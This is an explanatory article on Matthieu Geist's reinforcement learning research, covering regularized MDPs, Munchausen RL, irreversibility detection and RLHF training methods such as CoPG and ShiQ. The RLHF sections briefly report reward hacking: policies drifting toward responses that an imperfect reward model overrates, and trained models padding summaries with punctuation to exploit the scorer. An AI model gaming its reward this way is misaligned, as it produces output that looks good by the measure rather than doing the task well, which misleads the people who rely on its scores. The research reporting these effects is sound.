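# Matthieu Geist on regularized reinforcement learning and Nash learning from human feedback

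## Who is Matthieu Geist, and what has he worked on?

Matthieu Geist is a French researcher in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. Two of his joint works matter most for training language models. In 2019 he published a general theory of regularized decision problems with Bruno Scherrer and Olivier Pietquin, and researchers now apply the same mathematics to language models. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback", which he wrote with 17 others, presents a method for training a language model on people's preferences without first reducing them to a score for each response.

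### Career

Geist has an engineering degree from Supélec and finished a doctorate in applied mathematics at the University Paul Verlaine of Metz in November 2009. According to his biography on Underline, a site for recorded conference talks, he was an assistant professor at CentraleSupélec from 2010 to 2017, became a full professor at the University of Lorraine in September 2017, and was seconded to Google Brain in Paris a year later. Earth Species Project, where he is now Principal Scientist, says he was one of the first members of Google Brain in France and later worked at Cohere, a language-model company. He is still on leave from Lorraine.

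Neither biography dates his last two moves, but they can be roughly dated from his papers on dblp, a computer science bibliography. In June 2024 he began to publish on language models with mostly new co-authors, so he was probably at Cohere by then. In August 2025 he co-authored a paper on encoding animal sounds with staff from Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that studies animal communication with AI. Pietquin, a co-author of Geist's since at least 2010, had joined the nonprofit as Chief Scientist in 2024. Earth Species Project's *Our 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes NatureLM-audio, an openly released language model for analyzing animal sounds, and joint projects with biologists on killer whales, zebra finches and carrion crows.

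By early 2026, dblp listed 122 conference papers and 18 journal articles under Geist's name, nearly all co-authored. His public record consists of technical papers and talks about them.

### States, policies and values

Researchers in this field usually describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, suppose a robot's battery is either charged or flat. While charged, the robot can rest, which earns 1 point and leaves the battery charged, or work, which earns 2 points and drains the battery half the time. Nobody recharges the battery, so once it is flat, the robot earns no more points. In this example, γ is 0.9.

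A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the expected discounted reward from that state onward under the policy. If the robot always rests, the value of being charged is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A q-value is the expected discounted reward from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. Working once and then always resting has a q-value of 2 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 6.5, compared with 10 for resting. Working is therefore the worse choice, even though its immediate reward is twice as large.

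Few real problems allow such a tidy sum. Algorithms rely instead on a consistency condition between one step and the next:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) q(s,a), where q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Here v is the value, r is the immediate reward and P is the probability of moving to the next state s′. The Bellman operator uses the condition as an update, computing a new value from the immediate reward and the current estimates for the states that follow. For the robot that always rests, an initial estimate of 0 becomes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches 10 as the error shrinks by a tenth with each update. In a large problem, a neural network replaces the table of values and sampled experience replaces the known probabilities. Both introduce errors, and much of Geist's early research was about how to cope with them.

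### Research outside language models

In *Kalman Temporal Differences* (2010), Geist and Pietquin treated the unknown values as something to track from noisy observations, much as a Kalman filter tracks an aircraft from radar readings. The method learns from few samples and also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. Their first version gave biased estimates when transitions were random, so they extended it to cover that case. Learning from few samples matters a great deal in spoken dialogue systems, where the program must decide whether to ask, confirm or answer, and each sample is a conversation with a person. In 2011, they and Senthilkumar Chandramohan applied the method to dialogue. Their system could learn while in use and could learn off-policy, meaning from conversations held under a different policy.

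In a second line of work, Geist studied what an algorithm should optimize. One natural choice is to minimize the Bellman residual, the gap between a value estimate and the result of applying the Bellman operator to it, because the gap is zero when the values are right. In *Is the Bellman Residual a Bad Proxy?* (2017), Geist, Bilal Piot and Pietquin derived a guarantee for policies that make the residual small, then compared this approach with maximizing the average value directly on randomly generated MDPs. Maximizing the value worked much better, though it had less theoretical support at the time.

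Theory and practice matched better in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration and Its Application to the Game of Tetris* (2015), by Scherrer, Geist and colleagues. Modified policy iteration alternates between choosing the action with the highest q-value in every state and applying the Bellman operator a fixed number of times to evaluate the resulting policy. The team worked out how approximation errors build up over the iterations. On Tetris, one of their algorithms beat earlier methods of the same family by a wide margin and rivaled the best alternatives with fewer samples.

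Geist has also worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains an expert's observed choices. Many early methods had to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. In 2012, Edouard Klein, Geist, Piot and Pietquin avoided this by recasting the task as classification, and they proved that the expert is close to optimal for the reward they recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related to learning a reward from human comparisons.

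Geist also took part in an empirical study led by Marcin Andrychowicz, *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?* (2021). Actor-critic methods train a policy and a value estimate together, and on-policy methods learn only from data the current policy generates. Published versions differ in dozens of details that researchers seldom test separately. The team implemented more than 50 of these choices in one code base and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. They found that the policy's initial action distribution, which is barely mentioned in many papers, strongly affects the result.

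In offline learning, the agent has a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything new, so it cannot correct an overestimate of an action missing from the data. Agents that explore often get a bonus for novelty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2022), by Shideh Rezaeifar, Geist and colleagues, proposes subtracting that bonus instead, which keeps the policy near the recorded behavior. The resulting agents were competitive with leading methods on simulated locomotion and manipulation.

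Mean-field games have so many similar players that each one reacts to the distribution of the crowd rather than to any individual. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Sarah Perrin, Geist and colleagues proved in 2020 that under a monotonicity condition, which roughly means that players dislike crowding, a procedure called fictitious play approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/t, where t is the running time. A follow-up led by Julien Pérolat replaced fictitious play with mirror descent, an optimization method that improves the objective at each step while penalizing distance from a previous point. Mirror descent converged considerably faster in experiments, on games with up to hundreds of billions of states. Geist's work on language models also uses Nash equilibria and mirror descent.

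### Learning which actions cannot be undone

Apart from his papers on language models, Geist's most directly safety-relevant paper is about irreversible actions. For the robot with the battery, running the battery flat is one such action, and an ordinary learning agent finds this out by doing it. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret, Pietquin and colleagues (2021) proposed detecting irreversibility from the order of events in recorded experience, without labels or rewards.

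Their central quantity is precedence, the probability that one event comes before another, given that both occur. Co-author Johan Ferret illustrates it with a falling glass in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021). The glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, so the precedence is 1. A rubber ball bounces back, so "high" comes before "low" about half the time and the precedence is 0.5. To estimate precedence, the researchers sample pairs of observations from a limited time window, shuffle them, and train a neural network to restore the original order. If the network's confidence in the order exceeds a chosen threshold, they treat the transition as irreversible.

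They then use the estimate in one of two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent picks an action that looks irreversible. The agent can still take such an action if the gain outweighs the penalty. Reversibility-aware control checks each action before it reaches the environment and redraws from the policy until an action looks reversible.

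The experiment on side effects used a small synthetic world where an agent must cross a field to reach a goal. The path to the goal is a detour, and walking on the grass turns it brown permanently. The reward doesn't discourage this. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, tended to take the shortcut and spoil some grass. Ferret reports that with the exploration penalty added, the agent avoided all irreversible side effects. This is encouraging because nobody had told the agent that grass matters. But this is a toy world, and the penalty treats all irreversible changes alike, whether or not anyone would mind them.

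Two further tests show when each variant is suitable. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and most irreversible actions lead to the pole falling. With the filter's threshold set at 0.4, a policy that chose actions at random reached the maximum of 50,000 steps, while standard learning agents typically managed fewer than 3,000. A strict filter is less suitable for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, because roughly half of all levels require at least one irreversible action, even though only about 1% of actions are irreversible. Adding the penalty to IMPALA, a strong learning agent, reduced deadlocks and still let it solve virtually every level.

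Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) criticize the method in *Learning to Undo* because its order-predicting network learns only from the agent's own behavior. If the agent seldom retraces its steps, harmless moves will look irreversible in the data. They also object that a fixed time window misses slower returns, that one global threshold suits few environments, and that the method cannot reverse a mistake. Their alternative counts how often the agent returns to a state within a set number of steps, and puts the agent back in the previous state after a bad move. In CliffWalking, a small grid world, this cut catastrophic falls by more than 99.8%. However, it relies on restoring an earlier state at will, which is possible in a simulator but generally not with a physical robot.

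Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, raise a different problem. Once an object lies on the floor out of a robot's reach, every observation looks the same, so their order carries no information. A classifier trained on temporal order therefore cannot tell harmless rest from permanent entrapment. The argument seems right, but it applies mainly to recognizing that an agent is already stuck. The fall itself still has a clear direction in time, and the 2021 method is meant to act at that point. Shaik and Venkataraman also found in simulation that rollback, learned resets and several safety-constrained methods all ended up trapped more often as traps became harder to escape, and that intervention helped mainly where the agent could still avoid the trap. If anything, this favors prevention, provided the detector is reliable, and its reliability remains the method's weak point.

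### Entropy, KL divergence and learning from human feedback

The entropy of a policy π, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how spread out its probabilities are across actions. With two actions, entropy is 0 when the policy always picks the same one and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) when each has probability one half.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another: KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/μ(a)). If two options each have probability 50% under μ, but 90% and 10% under π, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping π and μ gives about 0.51, so unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and infinite if anything possible under π has zero probability under μ.

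KL divergence is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard three-step recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. In RLHF, the policy gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x.

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. The result is the starting point for further training and also the reference policy μ.
2. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model r(x,y), which gives a single response a score.
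3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn high scores while staying near μ. The objective is the average of r(x,y) minus τ KL(π‖μ), where τ is the regularization strength.

Getting from comparisons to scores in the second step takes an assumption, usually the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)))).

The probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference in their scores. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers choose the reward model that makes the recorded human choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula rules out cycles, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Preferences pooled from many people can contain such cycles, and this objection is the starting point for Nash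 learning.

The third step includes a penalty because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted mostly to responses like those μ produces. If τ is close to zero, training can push the policy toward odd responses that the reward model overrates. The policy barely moves from μ when τ is very large, so the human comparisons have little effect.

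## What does regularization do to a reinforcement learning problem?

Regularization in reinforcement learning means subtracting a convex penalty on the policy, Ω(π), from the reward. The KL penalty in RLHF is one example. By 2019 many successful algorithms used regularization, usually with entropy or KL divergence, but researchers had derived them from different principles and analyzed each one separately, if at all. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) showed that one small change to the Bellman operator accounts for most of them, at least in outline.

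### A penalty inside the Bellman operator

For a given policy, the ordinary Bellman operator averages the q-values in each state. The regularized version subtracts the penalty from that average:

[Tv](s) = Σₐ π(a|s) q(s,a) − Ω(π(·|s)).

To find the best policy, one maximizes this expression over all probability distributions in each state. The result is a standard object in convex optimization, the Legendre-Fenchel transform of Ω:

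Ω\*(q) = max over π of [Σₐ π(a) q(a) − Ω(π)].

Without a penalty, the maximum is the largest q-value, and if two actions tie for it, there are many best policies. Geist and colleagues require the penalty Ω to be strongly convex, which roughly means curved like a bowl everywhere. Exactly one distribution then attains the maximum, and it changes smoothly as the q-values change, whereas an unpenalized greedy choice jumps from one action to another.

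When Ω is negative entropy with weight τ, both the maximum and the policy have simple formulas. The maximum becomes τ ln Σₐ exp(q(a)/τ), known as log-sum-exp, which exceeds the largest q-value by at most τ times the logarithm of the number of actions. The policy becomes the softmax:

π(a) = exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(q(b)/τ).

Other penalties give other policies. Negative Tsallis entropy, for example, leads to the "sparsemax", which can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero.

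The regularized operator is still a contraction, so applying it to any two value estimates reduces the largest difference between them to at most γ times what it was. This holds because Ω depends on the policy but not on the value estimate, so it cancels when one compares the same policy on two estimates. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single regularized value function, and the greedy policy for that function is the unique optimal policy of the regularized problem. Value iteration, policy iteration and the modified policy iteration that Geist had earlier tested on Tetris all carry over to the regularized problem.

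The regularized problem's optimal policy usually earns less reward than the original problem's optimal policy. If Ω always lies between L and U, the penalty can distort the comparison between two policies by at most U−L per step, so the loss in total discounted reward is at most (U−L)/(1−γ).

In a problem with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 0, always choosing the first action earns a discounted total of 10 when γ is 0.9. Both actions lead back to the same state, so their q-values differ by 1, and with τ = 1 the softmax gives them probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. This policy earns 0.731 per step on average, or a discounted total of 7.31. Negative entropy with two actions lies between −0.693 and 0, so the bound on the loss is 6.93, which guarantees a total of only 3.07.

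The bound is especially loose for weak penalties. It shrinks in proportion to τ, but Müller and Cayci (2024) proved in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the actual loss shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, at a rate that depends on the problem. In the example, lowering τ to 0.1 reduces the bound to 0.69, while the actual loss falls to about 0.0005.

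A fixed penalty can also protect against a wrong model. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved that a regularized MDP is equivalent to planning for the worst reward function in some set. For entropy and KL, the set depends on the policy, which makes the robustness harder to interpret. Protecting against uncertain transitions requires another penalty, which depends on the value function. With this penalty, evaluating a policy on a 5×5 grid world took 0.02 seconds, compared with 54.8 seconds for a standard robust method.

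### Fixed penalties and mirror descent

So far the penalty has stayed the same throughout training, as it does in two well-known algorithms. Soft Q-learning is value iteration with an entropy term. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) uses the same term but trains a separate network to approximate the softmax policy, which helps when there are too many actions to list. The RLHF penalty for deviating from the reference policy μ is also fixed.

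The alternative is to penalize each new policy for differing from the previous one. With KL divergence as the penalty, the update is

πₖ₊₁ = the policy that maximizes Σₐ π(a) qₖ(a) − τ KL(π‖πₖ),

and its solution is πₖ₊₁(a) ∝ πₖ(a) exp(qₖ(a)/τ). This is mirror descent, with the q-values in the role of the gradient. The penalty slows each step without pulling the policy toward any fixed point, so the method can still reach the optimum of the original problem. In the two-action example, starting from even odds and with τ at 1, the probability of the better action goes 0.731, 0.881, 0.953, 0.982 and on toward 1. A fixed entropy penalty would leave it at 0.731 forever.

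Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO) both fall into this category. They limit the KL divergence from the previous policy when they improve the policy, but leave out the KL penalty when they evaluate it. The match is not exact, since TRPO, for instance, imposes a hard limit on the divergence where the theory uses a penalty.

Geist and colleagues then analyzed the case where every update contains errors, as it does in practice. For a fixed penalty, they obtained the same error bound as for the unregularized algorithm. They took this as a justification for using regularized MDPs, but acknowledged that it does not explain why the regularized algorithms perform so well. They suggested that more random policies might spread errors less harmfully, but did not prove it.

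Their bound for mirror descent did not explain it either. Without errors, they could show that the average loss over K updates falls like 1/K, slower than the γᴷ rate of ordinary value iteration. With errors, the bound added up their sizes, so an overestimate and an underestimate counted as two errors even if they canceled. An older algorithm, Dynamic Policy Programming, had a better bound in which errors of opposite sign could cancel, but in 2019 nobody knew whether that result would generalize.

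### Why errors average out

Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, showed that it does for value iteration with a KL penalty. Geist was one of the six authors. The key step is to apply the mirror descent update repeatedly. Each policy is the previous one multiplied by exp(qₖ/τ), so after k updates from a uniform start,

πₖ₊₁(a) ∝ exp((q₀(a) + q₁(a) + … + qₖ(a))/τ).

The new policy is thus a softmax of the sum of all q-values so far, though the algorithm never computes that sum explicitly. This equals a softmax of their average at a temperature that falls with every update, so the policy becomes more deterministic over time.

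Suppose action A is better than action B by 0.1, but four successive updates estimate the gap as +0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and +0.3. A greedy policy uses only the latest estimate, so it picks A, B, B and A, changing its choice twice. The regularized policy uses the running sum of the estimates, which is 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. With τ at 1, it gives A a probability of 62%, 55%, 52% and 60%, slightly favoring the better action throughout because the sum stays positive.

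The same averaging appears in the error bound. Write eⱼ for the error in update j, ‖·‖ for the largest absolute value over all states and actions, r_max for the largest reward in absolute value and |A| for the number of actions. If KL is the only penalty, then

‖q\* − q_πₖ‖ ≤ 2/(1−γ) · ‖(1/k) Σⱼ eⱼ‖ + 4/(1−γ)² · (r_max + τ ln|A|)/k.

The left side is the loss of the current policy. The first term on the right contains the size of the average error, so errors can cancel. The corresponding term for ordinary value iteration averages the error sizes, which cannot cancel, and its multiplier is 2/(1−γ)². When γ is 0.99, the multiplier is 200 with the KL penalty and 20,000 without it. The meta-review of *Leverage the Average* (2020) for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published it, singled out this improvement as significant and recommended the paper for an oral presentation.

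The second term accounts for the loss from changing the policy slowly. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, no policy's return can be more than 200 below the optimum. This term alone exceeds 200 for the first 200 updates, so the bound is useful only for long training runs.

It also depends on conditions that deep reinforcement learning does not meet. The proof allows errors in the value estimates but requires an exact policy update, which is easy with a table. With neural networks, the exact new policy depends on the previous one, which depends on the one before, so an exact update would mean storing every network since the start of training. Practical algorithms train a new network to approximate the update, which introduces errors that the proof does not cover.

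Independent errors with mean zero average out, and the method then converges to the optimum. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that repeats, such as when a network overestimates the same action in every update. The bound still holds in that case, but it guarantees much less.

Adding an entropy penalty to the KL penalty changes the plain average into a weighted one, in which older q-values gradually lose influence. The experiments in *Leverage the Average* suggested that the KL penalty alone might be enough, and perhaps better.

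### Munchausen reinforcement learning

Later in 2020, three of the same authors found a way around the problem of the exact update. Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020), in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, add a multiple of the log-probability of the chosen action to the reward:

r + ατ ln π(a|s), with α between 0 and 1.

A log-probability is never positive, so the agent receives a small penalty for actions that its current policy makes unlikely, and almost none for actions it is nearly sure to take. The agent uses its own guess about good actions as a training signal. The name comes from Baron Munchausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

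The term looks like the opposite of an entropy bonus, which rewards unlikely actions. The method keeps a standard entropy bonus as well, and the two together amount to a KL penalty. Take α = 1 and define q′ = q − τ ln πₖ. Substituting this into the entropy-regularized objective gives

Σₐ π(a) q(a) − τ Σₐ π(a) ln π(a) = Σₐ π(a) q′(a) − τ KL(π‖πₖ).

The softmax of q is therefore also the exact solution of the KL-regularized update for q′. Computing it requires only the current network, so there is no need to store old policies. For smaller α, the method is equivalent to combining a KL penalty of strength ατ with an entropy penalty of strength (1−α)τ.

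To test the idea, the team modified DQN, a classic deep learning agent for Atari games, and IQN, a newer agent that learns the whole distribution of future rewards, not just their average. They trained each agent on 60 games for 200 million frames per game, with three random seeds. The games used "sticky actions", which make the outcome of a move partly random. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is a human score.

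| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 71% | 23 |
| Munchausen-DQN | 340% | 124% | 37 |
| C51 | 339% | 111% | 33 |
| IQN | 441% | 139% | 41 |
| Rainbow | 414% | 150% | 43 |
| Munchausen-IQN | 563% | 165% | 43 |

C51 is an older distributional agent, and Rainbow combines it with other improvements. Munchausen-DQN beat DQN on 53 of the 60 games, and Munchausen-IQN beat IQN on 40.

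Part of the gain over DQN came from the modified agent's use of a different optimizer, Adam, rather than from regularization. DQN with Adam alone was already competitive with C51. The ablation is more informative because every variant in it used Adam. Adding only an entropy bonus, at either of the two strengths tested, did not improve on DQN with Adam. Adding the Munchausen (log-policy) term as well clearly improved both the mean and the median. This is good evidence that the term helps, but it does not establish that it helps by averaging errors.

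*Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a second explanation, the action gap, which is the difference in q-value between the best action and the others. A larger gap makes small errors less likely to change the agent's choice. Without errors, the Munchausen term multiplies the gap by (1+α)/(1−α), or 19 at the experiments' α of 0.9. But on the game Asterix, Advantage Learning, an older method designed to widen the gap, widened it more than Munchausen-DQN did and scored about 13,000, against 20,000 for Munchausen-DQN and 15,000 for DQN with Adam, so the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation. One reviewer argued in the paper's NeurIPS review file, citing earlier work, that what matters is how even the gap is across states.

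One reviewer pointed out that an agent called FQF had already scored higher than IQN and Rainbow, so beating those two did not make Munchausen-IQN the state of the art. Another thought the algorithm was too close to existing entropy-regularized methods to deserve a new name, and doubted that the error bound could apply to deep learning, since *Leverage the Average* had explicitly ruled this out.

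The algebra above seems to answer the last point for the policy update, because the softmax is exact when the list of actions is finite. The agent in the experiments still differs from the one in the theorem. Its α was 0.9, so the average covers roughly the last ten updates rather than all of training, and the team also clipped the log-policy term to keep it from becoming too large. An exact update also doesn't make a network's errors cancel.

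### How many samples regularized learning needs

An error bound takes the errors as given, so it does not specify how much data an algorithm needs. To count samples, theorists often assume a generative model, a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. This removes the need to explore. Let N be the number of state-action pairs, H = 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, and ε the acceptable loss. Without regularization, every algorithm needs at least on the order of NH³/ε² samples in the worst case. Ordinary Q-learning needs NH⁴/ε² just to estimate the q-values, which is 100 times as many when γ is 0.99.

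In *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022), Kozuno, Yang and colleagues, again including Geist, proved that value iteration with KL and entropy penalties reaches the optimal sample complexity of NH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms that reached this rate without building a model of the environment needed special variance-reduction steps, but here the implicit averaging reduces the variance. The KL penalty makes the algorithm less sensitive to sampling noise. The entropy penalty speeds up convergence, so the algorithm needs fewer updates and can use more samples for each.

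In the version they analyzed, both penalties shrink to zero while their ratio stays fixed. Only the averaging remains, so the algorithm solves the original problem rather than a regularized one. This supports the view that a KL penalty can be useful even when staying near a particular policy is not a goal.

The guarantee holds only when the error ε is small, at most 1/H for the final policy and at most 1/√H for a policy that switches among the stored policies over time. With γ at 0.99, these limits are 0.01 and 0.1, on a scale where values can reach 100. Kozuno and colleagues could not tell whether the restriction was necessary or came only from their proof. A follow-up, *Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs* (2023), extended the near-optimal rate to problems with linear structure, provided the algorithm gives less weight to noisier data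 when it fits the values.

All of this concerns the original problem. Finding the regularized optimum itself, which is the goal in RLHF, may take fewer samples. The objective is curved near that optimum, so once the error δ in the q-values is smaller than τ, the loss is on the order of δ²/τ rather than δ. The number of samples should then grow like 1/ε, so ten times the accuracy requires ten times the data instead of a hundred times. Jia and Lan (2026) obtained such a rate in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, but with H⁵ in place of H³.

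Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the extra factor. A simple method suffices: sample every state-action pair equally often, estimate the transition probabilities, and solve the regularized problem as if the estimates were exact. Up to logarithmic factors and a smaller startup cost of NH, it needs

NH³ / (ε · max{ε, τ})

samples. Liu also proved that no algorithm can do better, even one that chooses where to sample as it goes, as long as ε is at most on the order of min{H, H²/τ}. The earlier analyses had treated errors at successive steps as if the worst case could occur at each one independently. Liu tracked how the errors add up along a trajectory and found that they cannot. In simulations of a small worst-case problem, the loss grew like H^3.02, very close to the predicted cube.

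For γ = 0.99, τ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10⁷ samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 10⁸ under the best earlier guarantee. This improvement disappears if the regularized problem is used only to solve the original one, because the penalty must then be so weak that τ is smaller than ε. The rate then returns to NH³/ε², in agreement with Kozuno and colleagues. When τ is very large, the reference policy is already close to optimal and no data are needed.

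Liu's result settles the question for a table of states with a simulator and known rewards, except for a gap in the range of ε when τ is larger than about H. It does not cover neural networks or agents that must gather their own data. For such agents, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the total loss during learning grows only logarithmically with time, but the best dependence on the horizon is still unknown in that setting.

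## How does the theory apply to training language models?

RLHF is a regularized decision problem with a single step. The prompt x is the state, the complete response y is the action, and the episode then ends. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − τ KL(π‖μ),

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

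KL divergence is strongly convex, so by the Legendre-Fenchel argument exactly one policy is best. To find it for a given prompt, consider moving a little probability from one response to another. At the maximum, no such move can raise the objective, so the marginal gain from extra probability must be equal for all responses. Up to a constant, that gain is r(y) − τ ln(π(y)/μ(y)). The best policy π\* therefore satisfies

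r(y) − τ ln(π\*(y)/μ(y)) = c for every response y.

Solving for π\* gives

π\*(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ) and c = τ ln Z.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with μ = (0.5, 0.5), r = (1, 0) and τ = 0.5. The formula gives π\* = (0.881, 0.119). The quantity r − τ ln(π\*/μ) is then the same for both responses, since 1 − 0.5 ln(0.881/0.5) = 0.717 and 0 − 0.5 ln(0.119/0.5) = 0.717. This is also the highest J any policy can reach. Staying at μ gives J = 0.5, and always giving the first response gives J = 0.653.

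The formula also applies outside language models. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) present it as a standard model of human choice, in which people weigh reward against a penalty for departing from a default.

Nobody can apply the formula for π\* directly to a language model, because its normalizing constant Z is a sum over all possible responses. Developers usually approximate π\* by policy gradient. They sample responses from the current policy, score them, and raise the probability of those that score above a baseline. This method is on-policy, so every update needs newly generated text, which takes a lot of compute.

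### Contrastive Policy Gradient

The constant c is unknown, but it is the same for every response, so subtracting one response from another removes it. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, built a training method (CoPG) on this fact. Write g(y) = r(y) − τ ln(π(y)/μ(y)) for the regularized reward of a response. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, CoPG minimizes a loss equivalent to

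(g(y) − g(y′))².

In the example, a policy that starts at μ has regularized rewards of 1 and 0, so the update makes the first response more likely. If training overshoots to (0.95, 0.05), the regularized rewards become 0.68 and 1.15, and the update makes the first response less likely. The two rewards are equal only at (0.881, 0.119).

This loss doesn't depend on where the two responses came from, so they can come from people, an older model or the current policy. CoPG doesn't need importance sampling, the usual correction for off-policy data, which multiplies each term by the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the data's source. That ratio can become huge, and for text written by people the denominator is unknown. Flet-Berliac and colleagues proved that π\* is the only solution, provided the data can contain exactly the responses that μ can produce.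 No finite dataset contains all of those, so the theorem describes an ideal limit rather than an actual training run.

They first tested the method on a choice among three actions with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1, using a uniform μ, τ = 0.5 and 10,000 recorded pairs. The worst action made up 70% of one half of the data and 90% of the other. CoPG still converged to π\*, which picks the best action about 71% of the time. Ordinary policy gradient made the policy worse on the same data, and adding the usual baseline produced a biased answer.

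In the larger test, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, to summarize Reddit posts. It compared CoPG with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which learn from pairs of summaries labeled better and worse, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same equality as CoPG, but solves it for r and inserts the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where c cancels. The team labeled the pairs with the same reward model that supplied CoPG's scores. CoPG reached the highest reward, followed by IPO and then DPO. A likely reason is that DPO and IPO learn only which summary was better, while CoPG also learns by how much.

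The same reward model scored the summaries in training and in evaluation, and no person rated them. The experiment therefore shows that CoPG is good at raising a score, but doesn't show that it improves the summaries. CoPG's practical advantage is that the score can be anything computed on a whole response, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Cohere used CoPG, both offline and on-policy, to train a commercial model that it describes in *Command A* (2025). When used on-policy, CoPG is equivalent to an existing method, Reinforce Leave-One-Out, so only the off-policy use was new.

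All of these losses share a problem with response length. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so it tends to grow in magnitude with length, whatever the response's quality. In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) derived a version of DPO and IPO that divides each log-probability by the response's length. Models trained this way earned higher rewards at a given length, but late in training they were also more prone to exploit the reward model, producing summaries that ended in long strings of punctuation.

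Geist also co-wrote *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land et al., 2024), which found that making preferred responses more likely, or widening the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected responses, does not necessarily improve a model.

### ShiQ and the reward for each token

CoPG gives a whole response one score, so it cannot use information about which part led to the reward. This matters for agents that take several steps, only some of which succeed. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) returns to the full MDP, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state.

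A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Soft Q-learning turns q-values into probabilities the same way, so one can treat the logits as q-values and train them with a Bellman equation. Clavier and colleagues found that this works poorly without three changes.

The optimal policy is proportional to μ exp(q/τ), where μ is the reference model, so generating text would require running μ alongside the new model. Clavier and colleagues absorb μ into the new model's logits, so that an ordinary softmax is enough. Training starts from the reference model's logits, which don't satisfy the Bellman equation even when every reward is zero. Training should change nothing in that case, because μ is already optimal. Rewriting the equation in terms of differences from those logits makes the starting error zero in that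 case. The reward also often arrives only after the last token. A one-step Bellman update carries it back one token at a time, so it would need about 500 updates to reach the start of a 500-token response. Summing over all the remaining tokens carries it there in a single update.

With γ = 1, the resulting condition at each position t is

τ (v(sₜ) − v_μ(sₜ)) = Σ [r(sₖ,aₖ) − τ ln(π(aₖ|sₖ)/μ(aₖ|sₖ))], summed over k from t to the end.

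Here v is the log-sum-exp of the new model's logits, and v_μ is the same quantity for the reference model. The right side is the regularized reward of the rest of the response. At the first token, the equation is the earlier equality, and its left side is c, which is 0.717 in the two-response example. CoPG cancels c by comparing two responses, while ShiQ computes c from the model's own logits, so one scored response is enough. The training loss is the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all positions.

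On a 5×5 grid with a single reward at the goal, ShiQ, CoPG and DPO all learned to reach the goal. When the researchers moved part of the reward to a square along the way, only ShiQ consistently collected both parts. The pattern was similar with a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. On single-turn data about helpful and harmless answers, ShiQ roughly matched CoPG but, unlike CoPG, did not need data on which of two responses was better. On BFCL-V3, a benchmark where a model must call software functions over several turns, ShiQ earned more reward than CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO.

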